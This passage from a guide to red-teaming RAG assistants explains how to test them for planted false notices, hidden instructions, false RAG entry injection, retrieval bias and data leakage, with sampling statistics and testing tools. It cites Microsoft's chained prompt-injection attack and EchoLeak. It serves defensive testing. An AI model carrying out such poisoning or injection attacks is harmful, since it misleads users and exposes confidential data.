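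*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends the attack from single questions to a whole topic, so that a user who asks several related questions keeps getting answers with the same slant. The tested systems also rewrote questions using the earlier conversation. The researchers report that their attack outperformed earlier ones on every measure, and they found the defences they tried insufficient.

A tester who finds slanted answers has to work out whether someone attacked the system or the corpus was already one-sided. Suppose an assistant answers questions about the four-day working week from 100 relevant documents, 70 in favour and 30 against. Last month, 60% of the documents it retrieved were in favour, and now 92% are. If the corpus still has the same 70–30 split, that split can't explain the rise. A new retriever might, so the tester should run last month's copy of the corpus through the current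 software. If the share returns to about 60%, changes to the documents caused the rise, and the tester can check which ones now rank higher and who edited them.

Another check is to reword the top documents while keeping their arguments. A document that ranks high for its content should roughly keep its place, while one that depends on carefully chosen wording should fall. The tester has to reword documents from both sides, because a language model's rewrite may rank higher if the retriever is biased toward machine-written text.

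Neither check can establish intent. A campaigner who adds keywords to an article to attract readers may leave the same traces as an attacker. Someone who publishes hundreds of ordinary articles, as the Pravda network does on a much larger scale, changes the balance of the corpus. That balance would then seem to explain the slant, unless the tester also checks where the articles came from.

### Which baseline to use

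Measuring bias requires a standard for what an unbiased system would return. In the four-day-week example, suppose 30 of the 100 documents are well sourced, with 12 in favour and 18 against. Before the change, 60% of the retrieved documents were in favour.

| Standard | Expected share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure for both sides | 50% | 10 points too favourable |
| Exposure in proportion to the corpus | 70% | 10 points too unfavourable |
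| Exposure by quality | 40% | 20 points too favourable |

The same search results favour a source by two of the standards and disfavour it by the third. The three standards seldom agree in real collections, but the experiments with twin texts avoid this problem. Each source supplies half the corpus and the twins are equally relevant, so all three standards give 50%. Fayyaz and colleagues effectively use quality as their standard, since only one of the two documents in their final comparison contains the answer.

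Equal exposure protects a minority view from being crowded out, but it can make a fringe claim look as well supported as an established one. It also requires someone to decide how many sides there are. Exposure in proportion to the corpus doesn't require that judgement, and it separates the retriever's effect from the effect of the corpus itself. However, it treats every imbalance in the corpus as fair, including one that an attacker created by publishing more.

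Giving documents exposure according to their quality comes closest to what users want from a search, but someone has to judge quality, and their judgement can have the same bias the test is meant to detect. The labels in MS MARCO were meant to record relevance, but retrievers trained on them learned to rank machine-written text above human-written text. If the people who label documents as well sourced favour one side's publications, a retriever that favours the same side will pass the test.

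The choice of standard can depend on the question. For a factual matter such as the carry-over limit, quality is the right standard, because a wrong notice should get no exposure however many copies exist. For the paired test on mothers and fathers, the right standard is equal treatment, because the same rules apply to both. No standard is neutral on disputed questions of value, so a tester can report the share among retrieved documents, in the whole corpus, and among the corpus's well-sourced documents. Choosing the main standard before running the test prevents the tester from picking the one that makes the system look best.

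## Running the tests on a schedule

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, staff add and withdraw documents, the vendor updates the language model, and the operator rewrites the instructions, connects new sources and changes people's permissions. Attackers also find new methods. Even one change can alter how the system behaves. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) cites a master's thesis in which adding retrieval to an unchanged model made it more factual but less emotionally intelligent.

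Several audits have found changes in deployed products. Lexis+ AI's answers changed while Magesh and colleagues were testing it. The BBC found fewer significant problems in AI news answers in its second audit than in its first, while NewsGuard found chatbots repeating false claims more often than a year earlier. An old result can make a product look worse or better than it now is. Security fixes can also be incomplete. A year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot.

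### What Microsoft's red team learned

Microsoft, which set up its AI red team in 2018, has the longest published experience of such testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024.

The team first identifies the harm a failure could cause, then works out how an attacker could bring it about. For the handbook assistant, a leaked salary review would do more harm than a wrong date for the summer party, so it deserves more testing time. The team also acts as ordinary users who trigger failures by accident, since a harmful answer to an innocent question is probably worse than the same answer to someone who worked to get it.

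Simple attacks often worked as well as methods that use a model's gradients, such as HotFlip, and sometimes better. Gradient methods also need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. An operator with limited time should therefore try plain false notices and hand-written hidden instructions before optimised strings of tokens.

The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. Testing the language model alone would have missed the attacks in two operations. In one, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In the other, the weakness was outside the language model, in an outdated copy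 of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program.

Bullwinkel and colleagues have used indirect prompt injection against RAG systems in several operations. They advise operators to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output and can reveal any private information it receives with that text. On this view, no test can show that a system is safe, and testing and repair can only make it not worth attacking. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which they used on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models, and warn that a repair can create a new weakness.

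These lessons come from one company's staff working on its own products. The paper describes five cases in detail but doesn't report how often attacks succeeded or how much the repairs helped. Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, the same month the paper appeared, so even a company with an experienced red team can release a serious flaw.

### One cycle for the handbook assistant

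The operator of the handbook assistant could begin by listing every source that feeds the corpus, who can write to it and who may read it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Personnel department | All staff | Whether answers match the rules |
| Notice board | Any manager | All staff | A planted false notice |
| Suppliers' brochures | Outside companies | All staff | Hidden instructions |
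| Salary reviews | Personnel department | Personnel officers | Questions from other accounts |
| Notes the assistant saves | The assistant, from earlier conversations | The user concerned | Instructions that survive into a later conversation |

The list should come from the permission settings, because people forget old accounts and automatic imports. The tester should also try to reconstruct it using a clerk's account. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers can identify a system's sources from public documentation or from references in its answers.

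Each type of test needs a fixed set of cases, so that results are comparable over time, and a changing set to cover new risks.

| Test | Fixed set | Changing set |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The false fifteen-day notice and other known attacks | Newly published attacks and newly opened routes |
| Leakage | Marked documents and accounts of different rank | New document types and roles |
| Support | Questions with answers that people have checked | Recent questions from users |
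| Bias | The paired questions about mothers and fathers | Pairs on other topics and groups |

The changing set also shows whether repairs work beyond the fixed questions. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 1% on the fixed questions but stays at 5% on new ones of similar difficulty, the developers have probably corrected individual answers without removing the underlying weakness.

The tests should run in a private copy of the live system that meets the conditions for a realistic attack test. The copy contains real confidential files, so it needs the same access controls as the original. Its outgoing connections should lead only to a server the tester controls, so that a successful attack leaves a record there without sending data to a stranger.

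The tester should record the name, location and exact text of every planted document in a separate register, because a label such as "test document" in the document itself could help a filter recognise it. After the test, the tester has to delete the planted documents from the source folders, the index, any stored answers and the assistant's saved notes, then ask the target questions again. If the assistant still gives the fifteen-day limit, some of the planted material remains. Restoring the whole copy from a clean backup is safer when the assistant can write to its own memory.

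People then need to review some of the results. OWASP warns that automated tools vary widely in how well they judge whether an attack succeeded. Reviewers should check all reported failures and a random sample of the passes, because reviewing only the reported failures would not reveal the ones the checker missed. Liu and colleagues' graders needed four minutes per answer, and at that rate 100 answers take almost seven hours. The sample also provides the labels needed to correct the checker's overall rate.

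The record of each run should include the versions of the model, instructions and software, a copy of the index, the questions, the retrieved chunks and the full answers. The operator can use these to look for the cause of a change in results. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 5% after the company changes both its language model and its handbook. The tester can run each model, old and new, with each version of the handbook to look for the source of the rise.

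| | Old handbook | New handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 2% |
| New model | 2% | 5% |

Here neither change alone caused the rise. The new model may have trouble with something in the new handbook, such as rules set out in tables. This comparison is impossible once the vendor has withdrawn the old model, which is a reason to test a replacement while both are available.

After a repair, the tester should rerun the failed test and the whole fixed set of tests, in case the repair broke something else. For example, a filter that blocks the false notice might also block the genuine one. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, the manual describes adding successful attacks to the automatic checks that software must pass before release, and pairing each confirmed attack with a rule for detecting it in live use.

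### Changes that call for an extra run

Some changes shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test.

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New language model or model version | All four types of test |
| New embedding model, reranker, chunk size or number of retrieved chunks | Attack, support and bias tests |
| New instructions to the generator | Attack, support and bias tests |
| New source, or new people able to write to an old one | Attack tests through that source, and leakage tests |
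| New role or changed permissions | Leakage tests |
| New tool, such as web search or email | Attack and leakage tests |
| Large import or withdrawal of documents | Support and bias tests, and attacks on the affected subjects |
| Newly disclosed attack on a similar product | That attack and close variants |
| Complaint, security alert or suspected attack | Tests that reproduce the incident |

A vendor may change a model without telling its customers. To catch this, the operator could ask the same 20 questions every day and have someone check any answer whose meaning has changed. If an update breaks one answer in ten, the chance that at least one of the 20 fails is

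1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

or 88%. If it breaks only one in 50, the chance is 33%, so a daily check can catch large faults but can't replace the full test.

Live monitoring needs testing too. OWASP counts a simulated attack that fails to trigger the right alert as a separate finding. For the handbook assistant, the tester could connect the copy to the same alert system and check that a warning reaches the person on duty.

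### How many questions a test needs

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a few failures may be due to chance. OWASP recommends using statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring to distinguish a model's ordinary errors from damage by an attacker when the model is right more than 90% of the time.

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

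p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n for large n. This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that gets a perfect score on 300 questions could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. If staff ask the assistant 20,000 questions a year, that could mean 200 bad answers. The same table applies to human review. If a reviewer checks 100 of the answers that an automated checker passed and finds no mistakes, up to 3% of the passed answers could still be wrong.

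An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. NeuralTrust lists pass@k among the OWASP manual's measures, and in an attack test this is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, 20 attempts give

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little comfort if nobody would notice the failed ones.

Finding out whether a new version is worse than the old one takes more questions. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number needed for each version is

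n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test wrongly reports a difference one time in 20 when none exists. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For a rise from 2% to 5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 = 585

and a slightly more exact formula gives 588, so roughly 590 questions per version.

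| Failure rate rises from 2% to | Questions needed per version |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3,800 |
| 5% | 590 |
| 10% | 140 |

With 100 questions per version, the test would detect the rise in failure rate from 2% to 5% at most about one time in five. A tester could easily find no significant difference even though the system had become more than twice as likely to fail.

Asking both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed because, as in the paired bias test, only questions on which their results differ count. Suppose that, out of all the questions, the new version fails 3.5% that the old one answered correctly, and correctly answers 0.5% that the old one got wrong. The overall failure rate still rises by three points, but about 350 questions are enough to detect the rise with the same power.

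Frequent testing produces more false alarms. At a 5% significance level, 52 weekly comparisons will produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year even if nothing has changed, and running four types of test each week would produce about ten. The operator can repeat a comparison that raises an alarm, using new questions, before changing the system, unless the failure is serious enough to act on at once, such as a leaked salary.

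Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a slow rise in the failure rate. If the rate rises by half a percentage point a month, it goes from 2% to 5% in six months, but detecting the first month's increase would take about 14,000 questions per version. Comparing the current version with a fixed starting version would show the whole three-point rise.

### Why similar questions count for less

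These calculations assume that each question gives new information. Suppose a tester writes ten wordings of a question about each of 30 handbook rules, making 300 questions. If the system can't find one of the rules, it may fail on all ten wordings. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of wordings per rule, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same rule. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all ten wordings always pass or fail together. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 questions are worth

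300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55

independent ones. A test without failures would then allow a failure rate of about 5%, not 1%. Detecting the rise from 2% to 5% would take about 3,200 questions per version instead of 590. For the same effort, a tester learns more from one or two questions about each of many rules.

Repeating an identical question shows how often the system fails on it, which matters if the question is common or the failure is dangerous. In a test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. With 50 pictures, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. More repeats would reduce that margin, but they wouldn't show how the generator responds to other prompts.

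Attack tests have a similar limitation, because the confidence limit doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. If a planted notice fails on 300 varied questions, that is good evidence that it will fail on other questions of those kinds, but weaker evidence that a notice with different wording will fail.

### How often to run the full test

OWASP recommends assessments "ideally weekly or even more often", because models change and their answers vary. For a small company, weekly automatic checks may be affordable while a full human review is not. Running a weak test often can be worse than running a strong one occasionally. If a fault appears at a random time, the average delay before a test detects it is

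average delay = T × (1/d − 1/2)

where T is the time between tests and d is the chance that each test detects the fault. The wait for the next test averages T/2, and every missed detection adds another T. This assumes that the chance is the same and independent each time.

A monthly test with 100 questions and a 20% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 5% takes 4.5 months on average to detect it. A quarterly test with 590 questions and an 80% chance takes about 2.3 months, but uses about twice as many questions a year. If every test would detect the fault, such as a salary review open to all staff, the average delay is about two weeks with monthly testing and six weeks with quarterly testing. Leakage tests on permissions therefore suit a frequent schedule, while detecting small changes in answer quality requires larger, less frequent tests.

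### What tools can automate

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing framework, can generate variations of a prompt, encode them in different ways, run multi-step attacks and score the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it moved their work from manual to automation-assisted testing. They found that language models are reliable judges for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

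OWASP describes garak as a kit for red-teaming and assessing generative AI, promptfoo as a tool for red-teaming and vulnerability scanning, and Giskard as a source of test suites for machine-learning and language models. It says such tools typically specialise in standalone models or web interfaces, but it also lists LLaMator, which is specifically for attack tests on RAG applications. These descriptions date from January 2025, so an operator should check what the current versions can do.

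To test the assistant against the false fifteen-day notice, the operator can use a prompt-testing tool to produce 50 wordings of the employee's question, send them to the assistant and mark every answer that contains "fifteen". Before that, someone has to work out how an attacker could post the notice, plant it the same way, wait for the system to index it and confirm that the retriever returns it. Otherwise, the tool may report that the assistant resisted an attack that never reached it. The operator can write software for most of these steps, and PyRIT lets users add their own targets and attack methods.

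A person also has to read the answers, because "The limit is five days, not fifteen" contains the marked word but isn't a failure. People must also decide which harms matter most, whether a document is confidential and which standard of bias applies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT tests behaviour that passes through the model and doesn't run or control real autonomous agents. A tester therefore needs another way to check whether an assistant sent an email or changed a file.

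A tool's overall score means little without this context. OWASP warns that a model can pass most of a tool's tests and still be insecure, and that it may fail only because the tests suit a different type of model.

### What guidance and law ask for

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses recommends keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter and regularly auditing the knowledge base for hidden text and planted content. Its example of hidden text is a job application with white text on a white background that tells the model to recommend the candidate. The red-teaming guide adds tests for planted documents, manipulated search results, attacks that work across several documents, and corrupted caches of earlier results stored for reuse.

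Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth to ninth place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, with their scope unchanged. For the first time, OWASP checked its community vote against incident data. The data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Misinformation ranked much higher in the incident data than in the vote, but reached only seventh place in the final list. An operator who assigned testing time by rank alone might therefore neglect false answers. The ranking also covers every kind of language-model application, so it can't show which risk is greatest for a particular RAG system.

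Cyber Security News summarises one of the new edition's recommendations as "Authorize Before Retrieval", with access checks before the system creates embeddings. Checking only at that point would miss permissions withdrawn later, a case the access-rights test covers.

MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains the attack catalogue, ATLAS. Its *RAG Poisoning* entry covers false information and hidden instructions in indexed documents, and *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers text written to match users' questions. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers similar attacks in content that an agent reads through its tools. For leakage, *RAG Databases* describes prompting a system to retrieve internal documents, and *RAG Credential Harvesting* covers passwords and keys indexed by accident.

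MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes an attack that a simple test could miss. The attacker puts text in an ordinary document, and the language model treats that text as a separate search result. The text may include a false title, author and date. Monitoring tools register only the outer document, and the operator can't delete the false entry separately. A test for the handbook assistant could put an imitation handbook entry inside a supplier's brochure and check which source the answer cites.

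ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, give testers a shared vocabulary for attacks, but their entries don't set a failure rate that a system must stay below. NIST AI 600-1, which covers managing the risks of generative AI, links the quality of red-teaming to the team's background and expertise, as quoted in Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*. It recommends people from different disciplines and demographic groups. The Japan AI Safety Institute also found that planning and carrying out attacks takes a high level of expertise, and it tested a RAG system to write more practical instructions.

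Unlike these voluntary guidance documents, the EU's AI Act is law. Its Article 15 will require consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle, but only for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties on those systems. The article doesn't prescribe weekly or monthly tests, but a single test before release would be weak evidence of consistent performance over several years.

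Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its use. An assistant that only explains holiday rules probably doesn't, but one that helps decide promotions or dismissals could, because the Act lists those decisions among its high-risk uses. Article 15 also covers data poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of training data. A document planted in a RAG corpus doesn't change the training data, so it fits better under the article's wording on inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

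### Whether regular testing reduces failures

The case for a schedule rests more on reasoning and experience than on measured results. OWASP argues that previously secure applications can become vulnerable as models and attacks change. Microsoft's team reports using repeated rounds of attack and repair, but doesn't compare the results with those for similar products it tested once. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that red-teaming can be useful but warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

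The number of flaws found isn't a reliable measure of whether the system is improving, because a team that tests more will usually find more flaws even if the system hasn't changed. A falling failure rate on the fixed tests isn't enough to show improvement either, since developers may have tuned the system to pass those tests.

A company with many similar assistants could run a fairer experiment by testing and repairing a random half of them every month and testing the others once a year. At the end of the year, a separate team would attack all of them with new tests. The company would also need to record complaints and leaks throughout the year, because an assistant that does well in the final tests may have given wrong answers for months earlier.
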